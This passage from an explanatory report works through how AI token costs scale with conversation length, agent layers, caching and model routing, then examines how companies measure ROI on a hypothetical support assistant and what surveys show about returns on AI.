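The current assistant makes one call per ticket, so its token use rises in direct proportion to the number of tickets.

In the constant and sublinear classes, ordinary code does part of the work before the model receives any input. Neff and Scott cite Flexpa, which used 92% fewer tokens after it prepared fixed views of its database so the model no longer had to work with whole tables. They acknowledge that this approach doesn't suit every job.

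Researchers have proposed more formal versions. *Scaling LLM Agents Requires Asymptotic Analysis with LLM Primitives* (2025) treats a call to a model as the basic step and analyses how a system's cost grows as problems become larger and more numerous. Cognizant's summary of the research compares one generalist agent that handles every kind of request with a design in which one model passes each request to a specialist. It reports that dividing the work poorly can be exponentially inefficient.

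*Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (Wang, 2026) defines token complexity as the minimum expected token cost of reaching a specified quality of output. That minimum would be hard to calculate for a support assistant, but the definition includes quality, which Big-T's three factors leave out. The three factors also leave out price, so two workloads in the same class could differ 80-fold in cost if one used the largest model and the other the smallest.

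### How a conversation's cost grows

Token use can also grow within a single ticket, because the software resends the conversation with every call. In an example from the FinOps Foundation's *GenAI FinOps*, a customer asks a 5-token question, the chatbot replies with 50 tokens, and the customer asks a 6-token follow-up. The second call sends all 61 tokens.

If each turn adds k tokens, the first call sends k, the second 2k and the last of n calls nk. The total is:

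k + 2k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1) / 2

If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and resends all the earlier ones, 10 turns use 55,000 input tokens and 20 turns use 210,000. At $3 per million tokens, 10 turns cost 16.5 cents and 20 cost 63 cents, nearly four times as much.

Standing instructions and help articles also add tokens to every call, but they don't accumulate. If the assistant sends 15,000 tokens of them each time, they add up to more tokens than the conversation history until the 29th turn, when the two totals are equal. A company whose customers write two or three messages would save more by shortening its instructions than by managing the history.

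For long conversations, the software can send only the most recent turns. If it kept five, the 20-turn conversation would use 90,000 tokens, 57% fewer than with the full history. The FinOps Foundation puts the typical saving from managing context at 20% to 60%. However, the assistant may lose important details, such as an order number the customer gave at the start. Replacing older turns with a summary can prevent this if the summary includes the number.

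Some suppliers also charge a higher rate for long prompts. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by 50% when a request to its GPT-5.6 models exceeds 272,000 input tokens. An agent that added 5,000 tokens at each step would pass that threshold at step 55. Epoch AI says Claude's prices are the same at any prompt length, but the newer Haiku 5.5 has a separate rate for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens.

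*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, a paper described by Smith (2026) for Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, found that coding agents used 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code, mostly as input. That is far above the 5 to 30 times that Storment gives for reasoning and agentic work, but it is possible under the formula, since a single exchange uses k tokens and 45 steps of the same size use 1,035k.

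The same paper found that these costs are difficult to predict. According to the abstract, which OpenTrain reproduces, models underestimated how many tokens they would need, and the correlation between their predictions and actual use was at most 0.39. Human experts' ratings of a task's difficulty were only weakly related to its cost. On the same tasks, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. At $3 per million tokens, that could add up to $4.50 to the cost of each task before any caching discount.

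### Agents that call other agents

Each layer of agents multiplies the number of calls. Suppose that every agent above the bottom layer calls four others, and that each call costs as much as one of the assistant's current calls:

| Layers below the first agent | Calls per ticket | Token cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $0.08 |
| 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | $0.38 |
| 2 | 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 | $1.58 |
| 3 | 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 | $6.38 |

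With three layers, the tokens alone cost more than the $4 the company pays for staff to handle a ticket.

Real systems rarely branch so regularly. tianpan.co's *Capacity Math for Agent Loops* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. At those rates, a ticket would cost $0.30 in tokens with a single agent or $1.13 with a multi-agent system.

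Much of the increase may come from agents checking each other's work. *Tokenomics* (Shihab, 2026) measured token use at each stage as a team of agents, all running on a GPT-5 reasoning model, completed 30 software development tasks. Code review, in which agents repeatedly examine and revise the code, used an average of 59.4% of the tokens. The result comes from one agent framework and may not apply to customer support, but it suggests looking at the number of review rounds before trying to shorten the first draft.

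A company can't work out how much to budget for an agent with no limit on its steps. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the agent needs two attempts on average. But if a ticket is about an order that doesn't exist, no attempt can succeed, and the agent will keep trying until someone stops it. The FinOps Foundation warns that such a loop can use millions of tokens in minutes. Suppliers' rate limits give little protection because they cap tokens per minute rather than dollars per month.

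A limit on turns lets the company calculate its maximum input cost. If the assistant had to stop after 10 turns of 1,000 tokens each, 100,000 tickets could use at most 5.5 billion input tokens, which would cost $16,500. The company would hand unfinished tickets to staff.

Even with a limit, the average can be misleading. If 98% of tickets cost 7.5 cents and 2% cost $10, the average is 27 cents, which isn't typical of either group. The FinOps Foundation recommends reporting the median and a high percentile instead. Here the median would be 7.5 cents and the 99th percentile $10, and engineers would know from the second figure to look for runaway tickets.

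### When caching pays

Caching lowers the price of text that the software has to resend. Let w be the price of writing a passage to the cache and r the price of rereading it, both relative to the normal input price. Sending a passage once and reusing it m times costs 1 + m without a cache and w + rm with one. Caching is cheaper when:

m > (w − 1) / (1 − r)

At Anthropic's usual rates, where r is 0.1, the threshold is an average of 0.28 reuses per stored passage for five minutes of storage (w = 1.25) and 1.11 for an hour (w = 2). If the support company ran a little-used assistant at night, and only one stored passage in five was reread once before it expired, the average would be 0.2 reuses. Five-minute caching would make that input about 6% more expensive.

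Caching saves a lot in a long conversation because the model rereads the earlier turns at every new one. The 20-turn conversation writes 20,000 tokens to the cache and rereads 190,000. At Anthropic's five-minute cache rates, this costs as much as 44,000 ordinary input tokens, 79% less than without caching. A 10-turn conversation costs as much as 17,000. Doubling the turns multiplies the cost by 2.6 instead of 3.8, which is still faster than the conversation grows. UT Austin's *Token efficiency* notes that caching doesn't shrink the context. The model still has to work with the whole history, including anything out of date or irrelevant.

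Caching depends on stable text at the start of the prompt. The cloud provider DigitalOcean ran a 12-turn agent session on its own server with 2,080 tokens of unchanging text at the start, and after the first turn the cache supplied 98.7% of the tokens. One changing line near the beginning can prevent this, like the time stamp that raised the support company's input bill in the earlier example. Some companies may already get the discount without knowing it, because OpenAI turns caching on by default for supported models.

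### Routing requests to cheaper models

Model routing sends each request to the cheapest model expected to handle it well enough. One way to do this is a cascade, which tries a small model first and passes the request to a large one if the answer isn't good enough. If the small model costs a share c of what the large one costs per request, and a share e of requests is passed on, the cost relative to using the large model for everything is:

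relative cost = c + e

Every request incurs the cost of the small model, and some also incur the cost of the large one. With c = 0.05 and e = 0.30, the token bill would be 0.35 times the original. The support company's bill would fall from $7,500 to $2,625, which would cut token spending by 65% but the full cost of $30,000 by only 16%.

The alternative is to predict which model a request needs before calling either. With the same numbers, 70% of requests would cost 0.05 and 30% would cost 1, for an average relative cost of 0.335. The small difference in cost matters less than the information available for choosing a model. A cascade can use the small model's answer, while a predictor has only the question. However, with a predictor, customers with difficult questions don't have to wait for two models.

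Researchers developed both designs when GPT-4 was the expensive option. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou introduced FrugalGPT, a cascade that used a small model to score each answer's reliability and kept the answers that scored high enough. It matched GPT-4's performance at up to 98% lower cost. A year later, Ong and colleagues trained RouteLLM on people's preferences between pairs of answers to choose between a strong and a weak model before either answered. It more than halved costs in some tests without losing quality. These are best cases on benchmark questions, and a company's own tickets may be harder to sort.

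The FinOps Foundation estimates that routing can cut the average cost per query by 60% to 80%, but cites no study. If the small model costs 5% as much as the large one, a cascade would save that much only by passing 15% to 35% of requests on to the large model. It would save nothing if it passed on 95% of them.

The formula also omits several costs:

- Something has to judge the small model's answers. If the large model does it, the check could use up much of the saving.
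- A small model may need longer instructions or several attempts, so c can be well above the ratio of the two models' token prices.
- A cache belongs to one model, as the FinOps Foundation points out. If a router sends one question to Claude Fable 5.2 in the middle of a 100,000-token conversation with another model, reading the history costs $0.80. If Fable had already cached the history, reading it would cost $0.02, because Fable's cached rate is $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of its normal input price rather than the usual tenth.

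Neff and Scott encourage companies to include open-weight models in their tests. They observe that benchmark scores are levelling off and that cheaper models are catching up with the most capable ones. They attribute this partly to benchmarks that have stopped getting harder. That weakens the case for relying on the scores, because models that all pass the same benchmark may still differ in how well they handle an unusual refund.

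### When saving tokens loses money

Suppose the support company moves some tickets to a cheaper model and cuts its monthly token bill from $7,500 to $3,500. The new model resolves fewer tickets, so staff handle 2,000 more each month. At $4 each, these cost $8,000, which is $4,000 more than the company saves on tokens. The technology department sees its bill fall by more than half, while the cost of the extra work appears in the support department's budget.

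The change would have broken even at 1,000 extra tickets, 1% of the total. More generally, a more expensive model is worth using if:

increase in success rate > extra cost per task / cost of repairing a failure

The Sociable applies this reasoning to software teams. If an engineer earns $15 an hour and takes 15 minutes to repair a failure, each failure costs $3.75 in labor, and the most capable model has to succeed 25.6 percentage points more often than the cheap one to justify its price. That implies a price difference of about $0.96 per task. For a highly paid team in San Francisco, almost any measurable improvement justifies the higher price. On simple tasks, both models nearly always succeed, so the cheap one is the better choice for either team.

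The support company's repair cost is $4, the price of having staff handle the ticket. With the token counts from the first example and no caching, the thresholds are:

| Change of model | Extra token cost per ticket | Extra tickets it must resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5 | $0.0475 | 1.2 in 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 to Fable 5.2 | $0.15 | 3.75 in 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2 | $0.1975 | 4.9 in 100 |

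Fable costs 80 times as much per token as Haiku, yet it would be cheaper overall if it resolved 5 more tickets in every 100. Storment argues more generally that a model using a tenth of the tokens saves nothing if its output is unusable. The table counts only staff time, so the thresholds would be even lower if it included the cost of losing customers over wrong answers. Cost per successful outcome is therefore a better basis for comparing models than cost per token.

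Differences this small are hard to detect. The assistant now resolves 54% of tickets for good, and sending 2,000 more to staff would lower that to 52%. In a trial of 500 tickets, chance could easily move the result by 4 points in either direction. To have a good chance of noticing a 2-point drop, the company would need to assign roughly 10,000 tickets at random to each model, then wait long enough to see which customers wrote back. With 100,000 tickets a month, it could assign that many in about a week, but a company with 1,000 tickets a month would need about 20 months.

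## Relating AI spending to business value

Forrester's *Dollars And Sense At FinOps X 2026* argues that the value of AI has to justify its cost, and that token economics covers only part of that comparison. A company can send each request to the right model and halve its token bill, yet still not know whether the AI was worth buying.

### What the foundation has defined so far

In the August roadmap, the Linux Foundation proposed starting with the share of work completed without human involvement and comparing it with the current cost of the process. Many companies can calculate this share from records they already keep, and for routine work it is clearly connected to staff costs. At the hypothetical support company, the assistant permanently resolves 54,000 of 100,000 monthly tickets, or 54%.

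The roadmap doesn't define the terms. The share would be 60% if a ticket counted as complete as soon as the assistant closed it. The share might be zero if an employee glanced at every reply before it went out and a glance counted as involvement. It is also unclear whether a question about opening hours counts as much as a disputed refund or less. "Today" is ambiguous because once the assistant has been running for a year, the current cost of the process already includes the assistant.

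The FinOps Foundation's paper on token costs ends with a section called "From Token Cost to AI Value", which explains how to prepare the cost side of the comparison. For the outcome side, it refers readers to a Tokenomics Foundation text, *Classifying and Measuring Realized Value from AI*, so the roadmap's item on value measurement has moved beyond planning. The paper suggests that companies apply this classification to their most expensive workloads between the third and ninth month of managing AI costs.

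The Linux Foundation wants the AI Value Frameworks, a separate item, to show how to get from the total cost of AI to a return on investment, and how AI affects business models, labour planning and the cost of goods sold. It has announced a roadmap for this work but not a method. Apptio's description of the October webinar with Storment still presented the "value gap" as a problem that FinOps teams were racing to solve.

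Neither the roadmap nor the FinOps Foundation's paper includes a formula for ROI, a rule for estimating what would have happened without the AI, or a test of when saved time counts as money. The support company could report a return of 700% or 50%, depending largely on how it fills those gaps.

### From an outcome to a return

A company has to choose an outcome before it can value it, and the FinOps Foundation recommends one that someone in the business is responsible for, such as a resolved ticket or a processed insurance claim. The cost and the outcome also have to cover the same work. If the AI bill covers email and chat but the ticket count covers only email, the cost per ticket will be too high. Storment told SiliconANGLE (2026) that organisations struggle most to work out who is responsible for a giant AI bill and what those people use the AI for, which they have to know before they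 can show its value.

The support company chooses to count tickets that the customer doesn't reopen within two weeks, and makes the head of support responsible for the figure. In the September survey, organisations with a defined owner for AI economics were 3.7 times as likely to be able to show value to their chief financial officer. Appointing an owner may help, but well-run companies are probably more likely both to appoint one and to be able to show value.

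Next, the company should record a baseline for the old process before launch. The baseline should include the number of customers who ask for help, the staff cost, the time per ticket and the share of tickets that customers reopen. The FinOps Foundation suggests measuring AI use for 30 to 60 days before setting a budget. A support department that is busiest before Christmas would need at least a year of records for its baseline.

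The company then adds up the full cost of the assistant ($30,000 a month), estimates what the assistant changed, and puts a value on the change.

A hurried manager might calculate the return this way. Staff used to cost $4 a ticket, or $400,000 for 100,000 tickets. The assistant now closes 60,000 of those tickets, so staff handle the other 40,000 for $160,000, which saves $240,000. Subtracting the assistant's $30,000 cost leaves a gain of $210,000, for an ROI (the gain divided by that cost) of 700%.

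Four corrections bring it down to 50%:

| Correction | Staff cost without the assistant | Staff cost with it | Saving counted | Gain | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | $160,000 | $240,000 | $210,000 | 700% |
| An old help page already settled 20,000 tickets | $320,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 | $130,000 | 433% |
| Customers reopen 6,000 tickets | $320,000 | $184,000 | $136,000 | $106,000 | 353% |
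| Remaining tickets cost staff $5 each | $320,000 | $230,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 | 200% |
| Only half the saving becomes cash | $320,000 | $230,000 | $45,000 | $15,000 | 50% |

The help page provides the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the AI. Before the launch, 20,000 customers a month found their answer there without reaching an employee. The assistant replaced the page, so its measured benefit should include only the tickets it settles beyond those 20,000.

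The counterfactual can also differ from the past. Suppose the company would otherwise have spent $2,000 a month on improving the page, which would have settled another 10,000 tickets. Support without the assistant would have cost $282,000, and the 200% return would fall to 73%. A company that followed the roadmap's wording literally would compare the assistant with what the process costs today and miss this difference.

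The count of reopened tickets corrects for quality, but it includes only customers who wrote back. If someone received a wrong answer and gave up, the ticket still counts as a success, so the company also needs staff to read a sample of the tickets that stayed closed.

The rise from $4 to $5 represents displaced work. When the assistant fails, an employee has to read the conversation, undo any mistakes and deal with an annoyed customer. The average can also rise without any failures, because the assistant takes the easy tickets and leaves the hard ones, which always cost more. The total saving is $90,000 either way, but the remedy differs. Engineers can reduce the harm from failed attempts by having the assistant hand over sooner, but that won't make the hard tickets easier. Some displaced work may not reach the support department, such as refunds that the accounts team has to reverse.

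The last correction is for saved time that the company doesn't turn into cash. The assistant saves $90,000 of staff time a month, but salaries don't fall by themselves. The company saves cash if it cuts overtime, leaves vacancies unfilled or reduces a contract with an outside call centre. If it does this with half the saved time, the other half might go into a less hurried working day. A less hurried day may shorten queues and persuade good employees to stay. The company can count those benefits if it measures them, but it shouldn't also count the hours at full salary. The assistant breaks even when a third of the saving becomes cash.

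How much of the business value becomes cash depends on staffing decisions, which the people who manage the AI bill usually don't control. The FinOps Foundation's *AI FinOps* makes a similar division between FinOps staff, who ask whether the company uses AI efficiently, and senior executives, who ask how AI is changing its business model and workforce.

The finance department is well placed to check a figure for AI value because it can see whether money left a budget. TechRadar's *The six-stage journey* argues that the rest of an organisation believes such a figure once finance has certified it. The Tokenomics Foundation's board includes Arvind Joshi, a chief financial officer at JPMorganChase, according to The Stack's *Tokenomics Foundation has big hitters, complex challenges to tackle*.

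### What the automation share leaves out

The same calculation shows how much the foundation's starting measure can reveal. Let N be the number of tickets, A₀ and A₁ the shares settled without staff before and after the launch, and c₀ and c₁ the staff cost of each remaining ticket. The saving in staff time is:

N × [(A₁ − A₀) × c₀ − (1 − A₁) × (c₁ − c₀)]

The support company's saving is 100,000 × (0.34 × $4 − 0.46 × $1) = $90,000. The 54% automation share, A₁, is one of five inputs to this calculation. If the remaining tickets cost staff about $6.96 each instead of $5, the saving would fall to zero with the automation share still at 54%.

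ROI has a weakness too. It is a ratio, so it can rise even when the gain falls. If limiting the assistant to questions about parcels cut its cost to $10,000 a month and its savings to $45,000, the ROI would rise from 200% to 350%, but the gain would fall from $60,000 to $35,000. A company choosing between two versions of the same assistant should normally prefer the one with the larger gain.

### Estimating what the assistant changed

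The table assumes the assistant's effect is known. In practice the company has to estimate it, and the simplest way is to compare the months before the launch with the months after. Staff cost $3.20 per ticket before the launch, counting the tickets that the help page settled, and $2.30 after. The difference is 90 cents per ticket, or $90,000 over 100,000 tickets.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the assistant's effect from the effects of anything else that changed. If engineers fixed a confusing invoice in the same month, customers may have asked easier questions, making the assistant look more useful than it was. A product recall could make a useful assistant look worthless. The method works best when the assistant's effect is large and immediate and little else changes. A company can partly check that last condition by looking at how much its costs varied in earlier years.

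In a staggered rollout, the company launches the assistant in one region at a time and compares each region with those that don't have it yet. Suppose it launches first in the north, where staff cost per ticket falls from $3.20 to $2.30. In the south, where customers also received the clearer invoice, the cost falls from $3.20 to $3.00. The assistant's effect is the difference between the two falls, 70 cents per ticket. Over 100,000 tickets, that is $70,000, which would make the ROI 133% instead of 200%.

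Economists call this difference-in-differences. It assumes that costs in both regions would have moved together without the assistant. That assumption is doubtful if the company started in the north because the manager there was keen or the tickets there were simple. Launching in several regions on different dates helps, because an unrelated event is unlikely to coincide with each launch.

A randomised trial gives people the assistant at random, so any other differences between the two groups are due to chance. The support company should randomise by customer rather than by ticket, because someone who gets a bad answer may open a second ticket. One group would use the assistant and the other the old help page, and staff would be available to both. The company would then compare the total staff time each group needed, including time on reopened tickets.

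This needn't be expensive. The company could leave 5% of customers on the old system permanently. Each month it would give up about $4,500 in staff savings on their 5,000 tickets but avoid up to $750 in token and infrastructure costs, for a net cost of around $3,750. It would then have an up-to-date counterfactual, which a two-year-old baseline can't provide.

Trials have limits too. If the same employees serve both groups, the assistant may shorten the queue for everyone, and the comparison will miss that benefit. A month-long trial won't show whether staff lose skills or customers learn to avoid the assistant. It also can't show how much of the saved time becomes cash, because the company decides that later. For a tool that whole departments use, there may be only ten teams to randomise, and chance differences between so few teams could hide the effect. A staggered rollout is often more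 realistic in that case, provided managers don't choose the order based on enthusiasm.

### Work that the automation share fits badly

Customer support suits the foundation's measure because the tasks are numerous, similar and quick to judge. Research has none of these features. Suppose a drug company pays for 20 AI-assisted searches at $1,000 each. Nineteen find nothing, and one finds a reason to cancel a trial that would have wasted $500,000. The ROI on all 20 is 2,400%. If the company had stopped after ten searches, it would have had an even chance of missing the useful one and reporting an ROI of minus 100%. The share of searches completed without a person would have been the same in both cases. A company can judge such work as a portfolio over several years and ask experts in the meantime whether the results are changing what researchers do next.

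Output is the easiest thing to count in software development. The FinOps Foundation gives a merged pull request, a change to the code that a team has accepted, as an example of an outcome. The Tokenomics Foundation also lists pull requests among the concrete measures tracked by the most confident respondents to its survey. But a change can pass review and fail months later. If AI saves $200 of an engineer's time on each change but raises the share of changes with a serious fault from 2% to 6%, and each fault costs $5,000 to repair, the extra faults cost $200 per change and cancel the saving. A company would need to track failures and rewritten code for several months after each change before claiming the $200.

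A new product has no existing process to compare it with. Suppose the support company uses its assistant to offer help at night for the first time. It can't count each night-time ticket as $4 saved, because it had already decided that answering at night wasn't worth $4 a ticket. The value is any extra business the service brings in, which the company could estimate by first offering it to a random half of its customers.

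Some work should keep a human check, and for that work a worse arrangement can score higher on this measure than a better one. Suppose the company restored its help page and had the assistant draft replies to the other 80,000 tickets, with staff approving each one. If that took staff half as long as answering unaided, they would cost $160,000 a month, and the gain would be $130,000 instead of $60,000, assuming the assistant still cost $30,000. Yet the share of tickets completed without human involvement would fall from 54% to 20%, and the help page would account for all of that 20%.

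A check pays for itself when:

chance of an error × cost of the error × share of errors caught > cost of the check

If the assistant gets one large refund in 100 wrong, the average mistake costs the company $1,000, and staff catch 80% of mistakes, then a staff check of a large refund is worth up to $8. This figure counts only the company's losses, so it understates the check's value when a mistake mostly harms the customer, as it might in medicine or lending. In such cases, the share of staff time saved at a fixed standard of quality would be a better measure than the share of work done without staff.

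### When the measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. Tokenmaxxing was one example. The automation share is harder to inflate than a token count, but a support manager whose bonus depended on it could still inflate it in several ways.

The easiest way to raise the measured ROI would be to hide the button that connects a customer to an employee. Suppose 10,000 more customers give up each month as a result. The company records them as tickets settled without staff, so the automation share rises from 54% to 64%, staff costs fall by $50,000, and ROI rises from 200% to 367%. If 200 of those customers leave, and each would have brought in $300 of profit, the company loses $60,000, more than it saved on staff. The loss appears in the sales figures, where nobody is likely to connect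 it to the button.

The manager could also split one enquiry into three tickets, two of which the assistant can close easily, or let the old help page go out of date so that the baseline looks worse. None of this has to be intentional. Engineers who adjust the assistant to close more tickets may choose a version that discourages people from writing back, because it scored best.

One defence is to pair the automation share with figures that would get worse if someone manipulated it, such as repeat contacts, phone calls and lost customers. The company can also set its definitions before the launch and have people with no stake in the result review a random sample of closed tickets. The strongest protection is to compare the 5% of customers still on the old system with the rest, looking at how many stay and how much they buy. This comparison would show if hiding the button had raised the automation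 share but lowered sales in the same group.

All of this costs money, and a determined manager can still find something that nobody measures. Companies could reduce the temptation by using the automation share to find problems but not to set bonuses. A published standard makes that harder, because once every vendor reports the same number, buyers will compare products by it and vendors will try to raise it. If the Tokenomics Foundation settles on the automation share, it should require a quality figure alongside it.

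### Margins and prices

Fuller separates AI that employees use for their own work from AI that customers use as part of a product, according to TFiR. The return on an internal tool comes mostly from lower costs. With a product, the company also has to decide what to charge.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting cost of goods sold, which is the direct cost of delivering a product. Conventional software costs very little to supply to one more user, so vendors have been able to charge a flat fee and keep most of it. An AI feature adds a cost every time someone uses it. If a vendor charges $40 a month per user and an ordinary user costs $10 to serve, the loss on one heavy user who costs $200 cancels the gross profit on more than five ordinary ones.

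The margin also depends on what the vendor counts as direct costs. If the help-desk vendor that charges $0.60 for each ticket it resolves for good had the same volume and costs as the support company's own assistant, it would earn $32,400 from 54,000 resolutions. Its gross margin would be 54% if it counted only tokens and surrounding infrastructure as direct costs, but 7% if it also included staff and licences. An investor comparing two AI companies would need to know which method each one used, and the planned work on cost of goods sold could help with that.

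The buyer pays for failed attempts under a price per token, while the vendor pays for them under a price per resolution. At a full cost of $0.30 per ticket and a price of $0.60 per resolution, the vendor breaks even when it resolves half the tickets. If a customer's tickets are harder than average and the vendor resolves only 45% of them, the vendor loses an average of 3 cents per ticket. It will therefore want to charge that customer more or turn away the hardest tickets, and the contract has to define a resolution precisely.

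In the Tokenomics Foundation's survey, 52% of respondents had changed their pricing because of AI or were considering it, 30% reported no change and 18% said it was too early to tell. The 52% includes companies that were only considering a change, so the share that had changed their pricing may be smaller.

Fuller describes engineering and pricing as two ways to change the margin on a useful outcome. Engineers lower its cost, and whoever sets the price decides what it sells for. Fuller argues that FinOps staff can report credibly on that margin because they do neither job.

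The support company doesn't sell its assistant, but the assistant still affects its margin. If the company has sales of $5 million a month and counts support as a direct cost, a gain of $60,000 would add 1.2 percentage points to its gross margin, and a gain of $15,000 would add 0.3. But if competitors install similar assistants and cut their prices, the company may have to cut its own, and its margin could return to where it started. Its accounts would then show no gain from the assistant, even though the company would earn less without it.

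## What surveys and experiments show about returns on AI

The support company's returns are invented, and few real companies are confident about their own. In the Tokenomics Foundation's State of Tokenomics survey, published in September 2026, 39% of respondents were not confident they could connect AI spending to a business outcome their chief financial officer would accept. Another 34% were slightly confident, 17% moderately confident and 9% very confident.

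### The State of Tokenomics survey

The foundation received 472 responses and sorted them into 11 industry groups. Technology and software companies supplied 40% of the responses, financial services 17% and professional services 11%. The median annual revenue was $1.8 billion.

The survey's other revenue figures are inconsistent. The foundation gives a total of $4.6 trillion, but its industry figures add up to about $8.5 trillion, and its mean of $21 billion implies $9.9 trillion for 472 companies. Multiple responses from the same company may explain part of the gap. The foundation labels the results a release candidate, so it may still correct them.

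The respondents aren't typical of businesses in general. Almost all (96%) used a model provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Only 18% of American firms used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses a nationally representative Census Bureau survey. Since 88% of respondents said their organisation had a defined owner for AI economics, many probably took part because they already worked on AI costs. Their answers are a better guide to large companies that take the subject seriously than to companies in general, which may be even less confident.

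When the foundation asked respondents about their biggest challenges, 43% named proving value, 27% named seeing and attributing their spending, and 7% named cost or pricing complexity. The gap between 43% and 7% is too wide to be due to chance. But the foundation counted unpredictable costs (11%) and efficiency (9%) as separate answers, so more than 7% may have been worried about costs. People who measure AI spending for a living are also more likely than others to see measurement as the problem. This may also explain why more respondents wanted better data from suppliers than lower prices, though most asked for neither.

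About 53% of respondents were moderately or very confident that they could see what they spent on AI, but only 26% were that confident they could show an outcome. Even among those with the clearest view of their spending, only 25% could show their finance chief a measurable outcome.

How bad that 25% is depends on whom the foundation counted as able to show a return. If it counted only the very confident, the figure is nearly three times the 9% average. If it also counted the moderately confident, the figure is no better than average, which would suggest that having a clear view of AI costs makes no difference. The group is also small, at about 66 respondents.

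The foundation also concludes that confidence falls as revenue rises. Its own figures, put in order of company size, don't support that:

| Annual revenue | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 34% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 14% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 17% |
| Over $10 billion | 23% |

Confidence is highest among the smallest companies, drops sharply in the next group and then rises. If the four groups each had 118 respondents, the gap between the smallest companies and the next group would be too large to attribute to chance, but chance could explain the rise from 14% to 23%. Small companies may find it easier to connect spending with results because the same few people see both, while the largest may have staff dedicated to that work. The survey can't test either explanation.

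Companies that used a model router were four times as likely to say they can show value from AI. The router's records may well help them do this. But a company with the engineers to install a router probably also has the engineers to track its results, and a company that has already shown value may find it easier to get money for a router. To separate these explanations, the foundation would need to follow the same companies before and after they installed a router.

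The survey also asked companies to place themselves on a scale from 0 (only open-weight models) to 10 (only closed frontier models). About 51% put themselves between 8 and 10, and only 24% expected to be there in a year. Most of the movement is towards a mixture rather than towards open-weight models alone:

| Position on the scale | Now | Expected in 12 months | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
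| 9–10 (mostly frontier) | 33% | 10% | −23 |
| 7–8 | 29% | 34% | +5 |
| 5–6 | 20% | 35% | +15 |
| 3–4 | 9% | 12% | +3 |
| 0–2 (mostly open-weight) | 8% | 8% | 0 |

Companies now at 10 expected to drop by 2.7 points on average, though they could not move up. These are plans, and companies have misjudged their future use of AI before. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared businesses' expectations with what they did six months later. In late 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. By late 2025, their forecasts were close to what happened.

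None of these answers measures a return. The support company could have excellent records and be very confident that its assistant loses money. It could also be gaining $60,000 a month (the invented figure from the previous section) but be unable to show it because nobody recorded a baseline.

### What companies report about their results

Opinions about AI are more favourable than the evidence companies can produce. In November 2026 the Linux Foundation published a survey of 225 founders and leaders in commercial open-source software, 72% of whom reported a net positive impact from AI. The respondents didn't have to calculate anything, and they work in an industry where AI is unusually useful. In the same month, *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reported that executives thought most companies had paid for AI tools without working out what to do next.

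A 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey asked about profit directly. According to Storment, it found that 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 6% were "high performers" that attributed more than 5% of their operating profit to it. A company that owed 4% of its profit to AI would miss this demanding threshold, even if the AI had been cheap and therefore an excellent investment.

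McKinsey's next survey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Nearly a third of all respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build its own with AI. This saves money, but the saving appears in the software budget rather than in any measure of work completed, and the company then has to maintain what it built.

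To get more representative answers, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to reduce employment by 0.7%.

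The 69% and the Census Bureau's 18% are not directly comparable, because the surveys cover different countries and define use differently. Company size also affects the comparison. Large firms use AI more, so weighting by number of employees raises the American figure from 18% to 32%.

Another survey from around the same time gave a more positive result. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives, who on average credited AI with raising labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025. Most responses came from a standing panel of chief financial officers, and the rest from members of business associations and Duke University alumni, according to the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026).

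The two results conflict less than they appear to, because a few firms can account for an average gain. If nine firms in ten gained nothing and the tenth gained 18%, the average would be 1.8%. The surveys also asked different people about different periods, and finance chiefs who belong to a research panel may work for better-run companies.

Baslandze and colleagues also found that the gains executives perceived were larger than the measured gains. They think this is probably because revenue comes later than the work. Executives may instead be overestimating what AI does for them, and the survey can't rule that out. In their August summary, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), the researchers conclude that the gains came mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than lower costs. If that is right, a measure based on staff time saved would miss much of the return.

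The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, although its effect isn't clear in national statistics. Companies choose what to tell investors, so these mentions are weak evidence of a return. The Bureau of Economic Analysis paper found that the benefits early adopters said they wanted from AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries, which is another reason for caution.

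### Experiments and rollouts in programming

Researchers have studied programmers more closely than most other workers, partly because software records what they do. The results range from slower work to nearly double the output.

The largest gain comes from a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

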